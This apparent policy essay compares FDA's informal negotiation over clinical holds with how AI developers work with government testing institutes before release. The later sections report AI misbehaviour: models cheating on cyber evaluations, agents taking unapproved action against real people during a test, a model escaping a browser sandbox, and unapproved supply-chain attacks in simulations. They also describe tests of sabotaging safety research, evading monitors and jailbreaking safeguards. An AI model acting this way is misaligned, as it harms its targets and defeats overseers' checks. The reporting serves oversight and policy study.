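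The most direct evidence should come from a pilot that CBER ran in 2023 and 2024 to reduce holds on cell and gene therapies. *CBER/OTP clinical hold pilot assessment for cellular and gene therapy INDs*, by Tull, Boehmer and colleagues, concluded that the pilot succeeded, according to Inside Health Policy (2025). The study team were current and former FDA officials, including Verdun, who led the office during the pilot. They know the files better than outsiders do, but they were also judging their own work. The hold rate had been falling for at least a year before the pilot began, so a simple comparison with earlier years would credit the pilot with a decline that had already started.

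Early contact probably contributed to the decline in CBER's holds, since the decline fits the timing of the meetings and settling problems early is an obvious way to avoid a hold. How much it contributed is unknown. A randomized pilot, or even a yearly count of the potential holds that reviewers raised and settled, would have made this much clearer.

### Influence outside the thirty days

Even a perfect estimate of *r* would cover only the thirty-day review. FDA can affect a trial years before the review and continues to give advice after it.

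| Stage | What a sponsor may do because of FDA | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a project | Drop a drug, or run the first trial abroad | The company's own papers, if anywhere |
| Planning the studies | Follow FDA guidance, or run extra tests in case FDA asks | Extra data in the IND, usually with no reason given |
| INTERACT or pre-IND meeting | Change the animal species, dose or product tests | The briefing package, FDA's answers and the finished IND |
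| Thirty-day review | Send data, change the protocol or withdraw | Requests, amendments and withdrawn applications |
| After the trial begins | Act on advisory comments, or change later protocols | Later amendments to the IND |

The early stages, when plans are easiest to change, could easily matter most. Influence and protection are also most likely to differ at these stages, because sponsors may run studies that FDA does not need. A column in Clinical Leader (July 2026) blames these defensive studies on uncertainty about which questions FDA will ask.

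FDA's influence is also hard to estimate when trials move abroad. ACRO, the trade association for contract research organizations, writes that sponsors considering China or Australia for a first trial often cite the time and money it takes to assemble an American IND. If the gout company gave its tablet to 40 volunteers in Melbourne instead of Boston for those reasons, FDA's requirements would have changed the trial a great deal, but whether anyone was safer would depend on the Australian review.

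A trial that never happens is even harder to assess. The drug might have injured its first volunteers or become a useful treatment, and nobody at FDA would know that the company had considered the trial.

FDA's Expedited IND Pilot could reduce both holds and informal resolutions, because reviewers would have fewer problems left to raise during the thirty-day review. Even an accurate count of both would then understate FDA's influence.

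### Why outsiders cannot count the cases

Section 312.130 generally stops FDA from revealing unannounced INDs, so an outside researcher can't get a list of all applications, draw a random sample and ask for the files. The rule protects companies because competitors could learn a lot from knowing which drug a company is about to test.

The remaining evidence comes mostly from holds that companies choose or have to announce. Publicly traded companies usually disclose holds to their investors, but private companies and universities have no such duty. *Is the FDA Pressing Pause on More Cancer Trials?* reports an investigation that found 33 announced holds on certain kinds of cell and gene therapy from 2020 through 2022. FDA counted 70 holds on all cell and gene therapies in 2022 alone. In at least half of the cases where FDA had lifted the announced hold, it had required a change to the protocol,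 so these cases give some idea of what FDA asks for when it imposes a hold, but not of what it asks for without one.

Company announcements can also be misleading about the reasons for a hold. Evidence comes from complete response letters, in which FDA explains why it will not yet approve a drug for sale. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) cites a 2015 analysis that found companies had never publicly disclosed 85% of the safety and efficacy concerns in these letters. Hold letters come much earlier and may differ, but companies have the same motive to omit embarrassing details.

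Even the official totals are hard to use because they differ. The Wall Street Journal obtained FDA data showing 747 holds in 2022. Pink Sheet's figures, also from FDA, add up to 495 for CDER (fiscal year) and CBER (calendar year). The three-month offset between fiscal and calendar years is unlikely to explain a gap of 252 holds. Perhaps one set counts every hold order, including repeated holds on the same drug, and the other counts applications.

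In 2017, former FDA deputy commissioner Joshua Sharfstein and colleagues proposed that the agency announce each hold and summarize its reasons within ten days of imposing or lifting it. ACRO wants FDA to report how many Phase 1 INDs it receives and how many it puts on hold, both before and during the Expedited IND Pilot. Both proposals would be useful, but they would mostly improve the count of formal holds. Investigators studying holds have suggested also surveying companies and examining FDA's review documents (CGTLive, 2024).

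FDA could estimate *r* without revealing anything about a particular drug, because it already releases totals. It also has most of the records. FDA's 2018 manual for CDER requires staff to document their discussions with sponsors about potential holds, and CBER has a template for telephone calls about deficiencies in an IND. Someone would still have to read the files, but FDA staff have done similar work. In *An Analysis of Pharmaceutical Quality Deficiencies Responsible for Clinical Holds*, Chatterjee, Yang and two colleagues, a team that included two students, set out to search reviewers' reports on INDs for manufacturing problems that affected safety.

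A random sample of 400 initial INDs would be enough for a reasonable estimate. For each one, FDA staff would record:

- every problem that a supervisor agreed could justify a hold, and the day FDA raised it;
- what the sponsor sent in reply;
- whether the doses, patients, monitoring or stopping rules changed;
- whether the application ended in a hold, a withdrawal or a trial.

If the true value of *r* is 75%, the sample would contain about 142 potential holds, and the estimate would probably be within seven percentage points of the true value. Comparing the filed protocol with the one that took effect would also show how many resolutions were only about paperwork.

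Finding out what sponsors would have done without FDA would be harder. One approach is to compare reviewers. Some toxicologists surely ask for lower starting doses more often than others, and if a division assigns applications mainly by who is free, similar drugs will go to strict and lenient reviewers more or less by chance. Suppose the strict ones question the starting dose in 40% of INDs and the lenient ones in 20%. If final starting doses are lower in the strict group, FDA's questions are the likely reason. If they are the same, sponsors were probably going to lower them anyway, or the ethics committees caught what the lenient reviewers missed. With enough applications, the same comparison could show whether fewer volunteers were seriously harmed under strict reviewers.

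## How informal negotiation fails and how the failures show

Even a full count of informal resolutions would not measure their quality. A reviewer may raise a problem too late or not at all, a sponsor may agree to something FDA had no power to demand, or the two sides may settle on a protocol that is still unsafe.

### Questions on Day 29

Marc Scheineson, a former FDA official, told Pink Sheet that the agency may start asking questions on the 29th day after it receives an IND. He said the sponsor then has to produce something like a small marketing application just to run more tests. Some trials go through three to five rounds of questions and never come off hold.

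A company that gets a hard question on Day 29 has almost no chance of answering it in time. The reviewer must then either accept the trial with the question open or recommend a hold, which gives FDA another thirty days after the company responds. *Reducing The Number Of Clinical Holds On Cell And Gene Therapies* (Kweder and Hilscher, 2024) cites a study of 33 holds in which manufacturing problems took an average of 8.4 months to resolve. Holds over side effects, protocol changes or laboratory data took four to six months. Asking a question on Day 29 instead of Day 15 can therefore turn a quick protocol change into months of delay.

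Peter Marks, CBER's director at the time, blamed both incomplete INDs from inexperienced sponsors and the center's workload. The number of INDs in CBER's office for cell and gene therapies grew from fewer than 400 in 2014 to 666 in 2020. Kweder, a former deputy director of CDER's Office of New Drugs, and Hilscher think reviewers without time to talk to a sponsor may "default to a clinical hold". Both now consult for companies facing holds, but their explanation is plausible.

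Scheineson gave no figures, and a lawyer presumably hears mostly about the reviews that go badly, because a sponsor that gets an easy question on Day 12 has no reason to call a lawyer.

The date of a question is more informative when considered with its subject. A reviewer can spot a missing test certificate on a first reading, so a request for one on Day 29 suggests that nobody had opened that part of the file earlier. An odd pattern in the animals' liver tissue, though, might reasonably take three weeks to find.

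CBER's Day 21 target should help, although reviewers can miss it without penalty. A sponsor could also promise not to dose anyone until, say, ten days after Day 30, which would give reviewers time to read the sponsor's answer. FDA would lose little by accepting, because it can still order a hold during those ten days.

### The Regenxbio hold

The best-documented complaint about a clinical hold imposed without prior discussion came from Regenxbio, a gene therapy company in Maryland. By October 2019, the company had treated all 42 patients in its first trial of RGX-314 for wet age-related macular degeneration. It also had a second IND, for diabetic retinopathy.

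On October 18, an FDA project manager told Regenxbio by voicemail and email that both its INDs were on full hold. According to Brennan (2019), in *Regenxbio Sues FDA Over Unexplained Clinical Trial Hold*, the only reasons given were "device concerns" and issues with the drug's delivery systems. A week later, a more senior official wrote that the first IND was only on partial hold. Regenxbio withdrew the second IND on October 25, and on November 1 FDA said it would send its reasons in writing by November 15.

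The company sued on November 7. It argued that FDA had given no advance notice and that the email lacked the brief explanation of the basis for the hold that section 312.42(d) requires. Livornese (2019) explains in *Gene Therapy Company Sues FDA After Being Placed on Clinical Hold* that Regenxbio also challenged the part of the statute that lets FDA use regulations to add grounds for a hold beyond unreasonable risk to participants. A win on that point might have removed some of FDA's other grounds for a hold in every trial, not just the two eye studies. The company was much milder in public, telling BioPharma Dive that the suit was a procedural step to preserve its rights and that it was still working with FDA.

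The hold ended within two months of the complaint. Jones Day's *Biotechnology company persuades FDA to lift clinical hold on experimental gene therapy* (2019) does not name its client, but the facts match Regenxbio's case. In the law firm's account, the judge held a hearing on a preliminary injunction and declined FDA's request to dismiss the case, and FDA then agreed to lift the hold. Regenxbio announced in January 2020 that FDA had lifted the partial hold after reviewing information from the company, which did not have to change its surgical delivery system.

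Information alone eventually satisfied FDA, so a telephone call before October 18 might have avoided the hold. But no court decided whether FDA had broken its rules. FDA does not have to discuss a problem before imposing a hold when patients face immediate and serious risk, and it may have believed that these patients did. That belief is hard to reconcile with the partial hold, which, according to BioPharma Dive, allowed enrolled patients who were still waiting for treatment to receive it.

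It is also unclear whether the lawsuit ended the hold. If FDA sent its reasons on November 15 and the company took three weeks to answer, FDA's ordinary thirty-day reply would have arrived around January 5 even without the suit. Livornese expected the suit to produce a fuller explanation from FDA, not a timely ruling.

Members of Congress Brett Guthrie and Anna Eshoo complained about the same kind of failure in a March 2023 letter to Marks, and also warned CBER not to use holds to gain time for review (Office of Rep. Guthrie, 2023). They relied on what researchers and patients had told them and named no specific case. One of the letter's figures also looks badly wrong. It puts CBER's share of all FDA holds at 90%, but the counts Pink Sheet later obtained for 2022 give about 23% (115 of 495). The letter is therefore better evidence that people were complaining than of how often their complaints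 were justified.

A hold with no earlier question on the same issue is the obvious sign of this failure, which CBER's current procedure should make rarer.

### Vague advice and changed advice

Guthrie and Eshoo also objected to CBER's growing use of written responses instead of meetings, because a sponsor can misread what CBER expects. They noted that Marks had said simple interactive meetings could resolve some problems with INDs.

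Suppose FDA writes to the gout company, "Consider whether the dog is an appropriate species." The company takes this as a suggestion and spends six months on a dog study. FDA's toxicologist, who meant that the agency would not accept dogs, recommends a hold. Asking about the comment in a meeting would have exposed the misunderstanding.

The letter asked for a reply by April 14, 2023. Any reply FDA sent does not seem to be public. In May, Marks told a conference that CBER was looking for "more mutually agreeable ways" to handle some of these issues and might borrow procedures that had worked in its other offices. The cell and gene therapy office had begun a pilot in 2022 to standardize how companies get clarification after a meeting. By early 2024, CBER was holding a record 171 formal meetings a quarter, according to Pink Sheet. That addresses the complaint about access, but companies can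 still leave a meeting confused.

Clear advice can also go out of date. Nicole Verdun, who then led the office, said a sponsor about to start a trial might reasonably ask FDA to clarify advice it gave five years earlier, because the agency's thinking evolves. Verdun first said none of the advice was "fixed in time", then corrected this to say some of it was. A company planning a two-year animal program would want to know which advice is fixed.

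FDA sometimes changes its advice for a good reason that it cannot share. Kweder and Hilscher remind sponsors that the advice may rest on another company's experience, whose details are confidential. For example, if a patient in one company's trial developed liver failure five weeks after treatment, FDA might ask another company to wait six weeks between patients, even though it had accepted one week at the pre-IND meeting. The second company would see that FDA had changed its position without knowing why.

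A hold comment that contradicts FDA's earlier minutes, with no new data or guidance in between, suggests a failure but doesn't prove one. Someone with access to both companies' files would have to check. The reviewer could make that easier by recording the reason for the change in an internal memo, even if the company never sees it.

### Pressure that no court reviews

FDA can sometimes get a company to "voluntarily" do something the law does not let the agency require, by threatening a penalty or threatening to withhold a benefit such as a license. Noah (2008), in *The Little Agency That Could*, restates a critique of this "administrative arm-twisting" from a 1997 article.

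Noah's examples come mostly from outside clinical trials. After FDA accused a drug company of unlawful promotion in the early 1990s, the company agreed to submit all its promotional materials in advance for two years, although the statute generally forbids FDA to require this for advertising. Procter & Gamble spent more than $200 million developing olestra, a fat substitute. FDA approved it days before the patents expired and warned that the approval would be void if the company did not do further studies. Noah argues that this threat ignored the procedure Congress had set for withdrawing an approval.

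A company that gives in to an informal FDA demand has usually lost its chance to contest it in court. If the company refuses and sues early, FDA can argue that it has not yet made a final decision, and courts have often accepted that argument in disputes over warning letters. An emailed question on Day 20 of an IND review is even further from a final decision, so a judge would probably not hear a challenge to it.

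Few drug companies sue FDA. For *Administrative Law as a Choice of Business Strategy*, Parrillo (2025) searched court dockets from January 2013 to January 2024 and found 31 suits that resisted FDA's power to keep unsafe or ineffective drugs from the public. Twenty companies, including Regenxbio, brought them, and only four were among the 200 largest drugmakers.

Fear of retaliation is one explanation for why companies keep quiet. A former general counsel of a large manufacturer told Parrillo that companies worried more than they needed to about "reprisals" from FDA. Noah cites a 1993 survey in which 84% of respondents had held back a potentially legitimate complaint for fear of retaliation. Neither source shows that FDA actually retaliates.

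Parrillo also gives an explanation for the rarity of lawsuits that is more favorable to FDA. Patients cannot judge for themselves whether a drug works, so companies profit from FDA's reputation for keeping bad drugs out. A company that forced its drug past FDA in court would lose much of that benefit, and its competitors and injured patients' lawyers would make sure people knew. The rarity of lawsuits is therefore poor evidence that FDA coerces companies, since they would seldom sue even if FDA never made an improper demand.

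Defenders of informal settlement point out that it is faster and that a company can say no. When FDA created a quicker route to approval in 1992, it attached conditions that Noah thinks it had no power to impose at the time. FDA told critics that companies could use the ordinary route instead. Noah concedes that agency threats are often just an efficient way to reach a goal Congress authorized.

A sponsor's freedom to refuse an informal FDA request means less during the thirty-day review, when refusing may lead to a hold that lasts months. *Governance by the Backdoor* also objects that informal pressure lacks the procedural protections of an order, even when FDA could have imposed the same terms directly. For an IND, one of these protections is the written explanation that follows a hold.

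Speed still seems the better argument for most requests during the review. If FDA could lawfully order a hold over a missing stopping rule, the company loses little when it gets an email instead. Arm-twisting is a more serious charge when FDA has no ground for a hold. Scheineson said that the agency used to leave questions about effectiveness until Phase 3 and implied that it now raises them much earlier. A threat to hold a safe Phase 1 trial over effectiveness alone would be arm-twisting in Noah's sense. (Not every such question is improper. A weak batch of a gene therapy can make it impossible to judge a safe dose.)

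A simple remedy would be for reviewers to name the legal ground whenever they make a request that could lead to a hold. A reviewer who could not name one would have to present the request as a suggestion.

### Aduhelm and the risk of closeness

Most of the failures above come from too little contact with the FDA, but too much is also risky. The best-known example is Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, although that case involved an application to sell the drug rather than an IND, and the main dispute was over whether the drug worked.

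Biogen stopped its two large trials of Aduhelm in March 2019 because an early analysis predicted failure, then decided that later data from one of them looked promising. Staff of two House committees investigated what followed and reported in *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (December 2022) that FDA and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in the year starting July 2019. The true number is unknown because FDA did not properly record all of its informal contacts. The investigators also criticized the briefing document that FDA and Biogen wrote together for FDA's outside advisers. The advisers largely rejected the evidence that the drug worked, but FDA approved it in June 2021.

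FDA replied that it had based the decision on its scientific evaluation of the data and that frequent contact with companies is part of its job. The second point is fair, since a difficult drug may need a hundred conversations, so the number alone is weak evidence. The missing records are more worrying, because without them nobody can check what the two sides agreed.

FDA reviewers and a company can develop a relationship in the years before the thirty-day review, which is itself too short for one to form. An FDA toxicologist who helped a company choose its dose at an INTERACT meeting, and defended that choice at the pre-IND meeting, may find it awkward to call the dose unsafe on Day 20 of the review. FDA's Expedited IND Pilot could add to the problem because it combines more frequent contact with a promise to stand by earlier advice. For the riskiest trials, a reviewer who took no part in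 the earlier meetings could check the final protocol.

Outsiders could see some of the disagreement inside FDA over Aduhelm because the agency's statistical reviewer objected in writing and FDA published the objection before the advisers met. In an IND review, FDA normally wouldn't publish a memo like that.

### Concerns that disappear in a settlement

Suppose a toxicologist tells a company on Day 18 that its starting dose looks too high, and the trial begins on Day 31 at the same dose, with one extra blood test. The company may have sent an animal study that fully answered the concern. Or the toxicologist may still have thought the dose was too high, but had four other files to read and accepted the blood test as a compromise. In either case, an outsider would see no hold and a slightly longer protocol.

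FDA's reason for ending the Regenxbio hold is just as unclear. It allowed the original delivery system after all. The agency may have learned that its concern was unfounded, or it may still have had doubts but not wanted to defend its procedure in court.

The company's own announcements were incomplete. On November 5, two days before it sued, Regenxbio (2019) disclosed the partial hold and said it expected to "file" an IND for diabetic retinopathy in early 2020. The release did not mention that the company had already filed one, received a full hold on it and withdrawn it eleven days earlier. The public learned this because the company went to court. When a company settles a dispute privately, there is no public complaint, and FDA's confidentiality rules keep the agency's account private too.

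The trial's results are not a reliable check either. If a bad compromise leaves each of 40 volunteers with a 1 in 200 chance of serious injury, the chance that nobody is seriously injured is 0.995⁴⁰, or about 82%, so both sides would usually think they had settled the matter well.

In a better test, an independent expert who does not know how the trial turned out would review the original concern, the company's answer and the final protocol. If experts often thought the risk remained, FDA would know its reviewers were conceding too easily.

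Guthrie and Eshoo asked CBER how often its reviewers contact sponsors during the thirty days and, if it did not track this, whether tracking it would be useful. A company could spot the first three failures in the table, and often the fourth, from its own correspondence. Spotting the last two would usually require FDA's internal files.

| Failure | Warning sign | Records that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
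| Late questions | FDA asks after Day 21 about something visible on a first reading | Dates of each request and reply |
| No discussion | A hold raises an issue that FDA never mentioned before | Hold letter and log of emails and calls |
| Vague or changed advice | A hold comment contradicts earlier advice, with no new data | Pre-IND minutes or written response, and hold letter |
| Improper pressure | FDA threatens a hold without naming a legal ground | The request and the supervisor's approval of it |
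| Too much closeness | Calls go unrecorded, or the same people advise and then review | Contact log, reviewer assignments and dissenting memos |
| A concern dropped without good reason | The concern disappears, but neither the data nor the plan has changed enough to explain it | First and last review memos, and both versions of the protocol |

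## How AI developers work with government testing institutes before release

In the United States and Britain, AI developers choose whether to let a government institute test a model before release. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation look for dangerous abilities and for ways around a model's safeguards, and tell the developer what they find. Their talks with developers are as informal as most of FDA's talks with sponsors, but neither institute can order a hold, so the developer decides what to fix and when to release the model.

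The US center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has had three names. It was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### The agreements

By February 2024, AISI had begun testing models before deployment. The US center signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, that August. NIST said the center planned to work closely with the British institute to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

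On May 5, 2026, the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also renegotiated its older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements cover testing before and after release, joint research, and work in classified settings. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among their aims and mentions no power to delay a release. AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft the same day. It had expanded its work with Google DeepMind through a research agreement in December 2025.

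The center's mandate still relies on voluntary agreements. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The center must also protect American companies' technology from burdensome foreign regulation, which is an odd task for a body that tests those companies' products.

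The June 2026 executive order provides a second route to early testing, in which developers voluntarily give the government thirty-day access to their models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. A developer can ask during development whether its model is likely to qualify. An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

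The White House finalized the framework in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. FDA's rules on holds are public, so a sponsor's lawyer can check whether a reviewer's demand has a legal basis. Outsiders could not do the same for a request an AI developer received under the unpublished framework.

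### When access begins and how long it lasts

Government testing has no standard starting point. Anthropic writes in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that its work with the institutes began as consultations and grew into access at various stages of a model's development. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, before the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the testing as ongoing work that was not tied to either launch.

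The two teams met about once a week. If each meeting marked one round of testing and repair, they had time for roughly ten to fourteen rounds before GPT-5 came out. A thirty-day window would allow about four. Thirty days may be enough to measure what a model can do, but it is a short time in which to redesign a safeguard and try to break it again.

The thirty days in the executive order end when trusted partners get the model, not when the public does. The developer and the government choose these partners together, as the law firm Taft explains in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. If the partners get the model several weeks before the public does, the government may have much longer than thirty days before the public release.

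A short test can also make a model look weaker than it is. AI agents do better on many tasks when they can use more computing power, and AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual limits changed both models' measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. An institute that gets a model late or has little computing power for testing could therefore miss an ability that a patient attacker would find.

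A report published after a model's release may describe findings that the developer had before the release. On November 26, 2025, two days after Anthropic released Opus 4.5, AISI published alignment tests of three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5.

### What the institutes test

The institutes test what a model can do without safeguards and how well its safeguards work. For the first kind of test, developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards or none. The US center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST. Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through a joint task force.

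In one test of the first kind, AISI builds a cyber range, a simulated computer network, and tells the model to hack into it. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with weak defenses, and a full attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. According to AISI, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16.

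OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish an AISI attack simulation, though on a network without active defenses, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. On AISI's hardest set of separate hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos 68.6%, as Digital Today reported. The gap is small, and which model scored higher matters less than a second company having reached about the same level.

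In the second kind of test, testers take a harmful request that the model should refuse and look for a jailbreak, a way of wording or disguising the request that gets past the safeguards. A universal jailbreak is the most serious kind because it works on many different requests.

In 2026, AISI also tested whether models would sabotage safety research, and tried to get past the systems AI companies use to monitor models internally. These tests concern harm a model might do without a malicious user. They could matter before public release, because a company's staff use its newest models first.

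In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut through a badly built test may score well without having the ability the test was meant to measure. Testers therefore have to read what the model did as well as count its successes, which takes up time in a short review.

Testing can also cause harm. AISI gives models open internet access in some tests and turns off some safety filters, to see what malicious users could do with them. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation in which AI agents took sustained, unapproved action against real people and organizations. The institute disclosed the incident and later tightened its security. Developers now have more reason to ask how an institute will contain their model, and to settle this before handing it over.

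### From a finding to a fix

OpenAI's 2025 account gives the most detail on how a finding leads to a change. AISI received unfinished versions of OpenAI's safeguards, a model with some of its restrictions removed, and the internal policy on biological misuse. It could also read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check for dangerous requests. OpenAI switched off some protections during testing, including the system that bans suspicious accounts.

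AISI attacked the prototype and reported the weaknesses it found. OpenAI's engineers sorted the reports, strengthened the safeguards and gave AISI the new version to attack again. When a result raised a new question, the engineers sometimes built a special configuration so that AISI could test one part of the system alone.

AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policy, and retrained its classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous requests and answers. OpenAI also fixed product settings that had let harmful material pass unchecked. OpenAI does not date each fix, but this cycle of reports and fixes ran for weeks before the July release, so AISI's findings almost certainly changed some safeguards before the public had access.

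Testers with this level of access find weaknesses quickly, but some of the dozen or more they found might never have led to harm even if OpenAI had not fixed them. A real attacker would not see the monitors' reasoning, and OpenAI might ban the attacker's account partway through.

According to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end, but its testers could still use sophisticated techniques to find universal attacks. Developing such an attack set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed an outsider trying it. That was a reasonable basis for a release, but OpenAI alone decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. The account mentions no threshold that AISI had to confirm first.

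Anthropic reports similar work by both institutes on its Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to block attempts to trick Claude into helping with harmful tasks. The institutes tested several versions before the company deployed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They also saw the classifiers' scores, which showed how close an attack had come to succeeding. Anthropic and the institutes were in touch daily during critical phases.

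Most of the changes Anthropic describes fix particular weaknesses, for example by improving detection of disguised requests. But after the testers built a universal jailbreak that the normal detection methods missed, Anthropic redesigned the safeguard to address the whole class of attack instead of blocking that one example. Anthropic says the institutes found weaknesses both before and after deployment, but doesn't say when they found this one. The redesign is therefore good evidence that outside testing can change a safeguard, but weaker evidence that it does so before release.

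In a third case, the US center clearly made its finding after release. It had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and used that access to learn how the system worked. It later tested the released product and found two security flaws. They looked harmless at first because other protections blocked them. The testers then combined them with a way of misleading the AI itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

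OpenAI could quickly fix ChatGPT Agent for every user at once, whereas a drug company cannot take back a dose that a trial volunteer has swallowed. Testing after release is therefore more useful for an online AI product than for a drug, but people who used ChatGPT Agent before the fix still faced the risk.

Online repair does not work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on June 16, 2026, and the US center assessed it. The center could warn others about what it found, but nobody could recall the copies already downloaded.

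Both companies chose which findings to publish, and both had reason to present the work as a success. But in 2025, NIST also attributed the improvements to the US center's research and evaluations, and AISI welcomed the two accounts. Neither company lists the findings it decided not to act on, so outsiders cannot tell what share of findings led to a change, just as they cannot tell how many potential hold issues FDA settles informally.

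A finding can be useful even if it doesn't lead the developer to change the model. AISI says its testing is meant to help governments understand the risks as well as to help developers strengthen their systems. A government may learn something from a test that only confirms what the developer already knew.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, after changing its safeguards because of test results. The company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for models that can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out, based on early tests, that Astra had reached this level. In later tests, Astra broke out of a web browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the Critical level.

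OpenAI then strengthened its protections against harmful hacking and extended its monitoring to every outside use in which the model operates tools. It had also tightened its rules for internal use. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company paused internal work that did not meet the new rules until that work complied.

These changes came before release, but OpenAI attributes the Critical rating to its own investigation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) credits "internal and external" jailbreak testing and names no government institute. The case shows a developer following its own policy, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI would have made the same changes without any prospect of outside testing.

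Two AISI reports on Astra came out after its release. In the first, published on September 28, AISI examined what Astra does without permission. It found that in simulations, Astra carried out unapproved supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target by tampering with software the target relies on. On September 3, OpenAI had described Astra as better aligned than its predecessor and better at respecting security boundaries. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra had received about half as many warnings for serious misbehavior as its predecessor.

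Both results could be right, since a model may behave better on ordinary coding work and worse in the particular situations that AISI set up. But a customer who read only OpenAI's summary would have been more reassured than one who waited for AISI's report. OpenAI's change log for the system card lists six updates in September, none attributed to AISI. This is only weak evidence that the finding changed nothing, because the company may have responded elsewhere, for example by changing its monitoring.

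The second report, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), came out on December 1, when both models were already public. GPT-6 Astra had been released 89 days earlier. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest cyber range. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a way in. Both Astra models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

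*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so its true success rate under those conditions is very likely above 75%. In April, the best model succeeded in 3 of 10 runs on a much easier network.

The test conditions favored the models. AISI turned off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore shows what Astra could do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards. An ordinary user should not get the same help, and a real company might notice the attack and respond.

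AISI considers the result consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating, so an earlier test would probably have confirmed the rating. The report may matter more to people who run networks. Constantin reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised on the design of AISI's harder ranges, responded that organizations must reassess their resilience now. They would have had more time to do so if they had seen the result before September 3.

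| Case | Timing | What changed | Who reports the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI tests OpenAI's biological safeguards | From May 2025, before and during the July and August releases | OpenAI fixed product settings, corrected enforcement and retrained classifiers | OpenAI |
| Both institutes test Anthropic's classifiers | Before and after deployment of Opus 4 and 4.1 | Anthropic repaired weaknesses and redesigned one safeguard | Anthropic |
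| US center attacks ChatGPT Agent | After release, although early access helped | OpenAI fixed two flaws within one business day | OpenAI |
| OpenAI rates Astra as Critical | Before release | OpenAI strengthened safeguards and monitoring | OpenAI |
| AISI reports Astra's unapproved attacks in simulations | Published 25 days after release | OpenAI attributed no system card update to the finding | No reported change |
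| AISI reports the Zero Energy results | Published 89 days after Astra's release | Britain's cyber agency urged organizations to reassess their resilience | Constantin |

Neither of the 2025 accounts mentions a company delaying a release because of an institute's finding. A delay could still have happened unannounced. Developers often do not publish planned release dates, so a model released two weeks late because of a safety fix looks the same from outside as one released on time.

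### Governments that limit testing

Government pressure can reduce testing as well as increase it. In 2026, the Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release. The administration later reversed the request, according to an October 11 Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

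If the request was in force in late August, it might explain why both of AISI's reports on Astra came after release, though this is a guess and the institute may simply have needed more time. The episode nonetheless shows that a voluntary agreement does little to protect an institute's access. The British government had a working relationship with the companies, but a request from another government was apparently enough to put that relationship in doubt.

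The US center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press story published by ABC News. One director lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

In October, the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention.

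A center with more influence in the White House might get faster access to models, while the public learns less about the results. The center has stopped publishing, so outsiders already have little chance of noticing if someone changes a finding. A developer might prefer unpublished results, because it can learn about a weakness without its customers hearing of it.

### Private evaluators inside the companies

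Private evaluators gained closer access to two developers in late 2026. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

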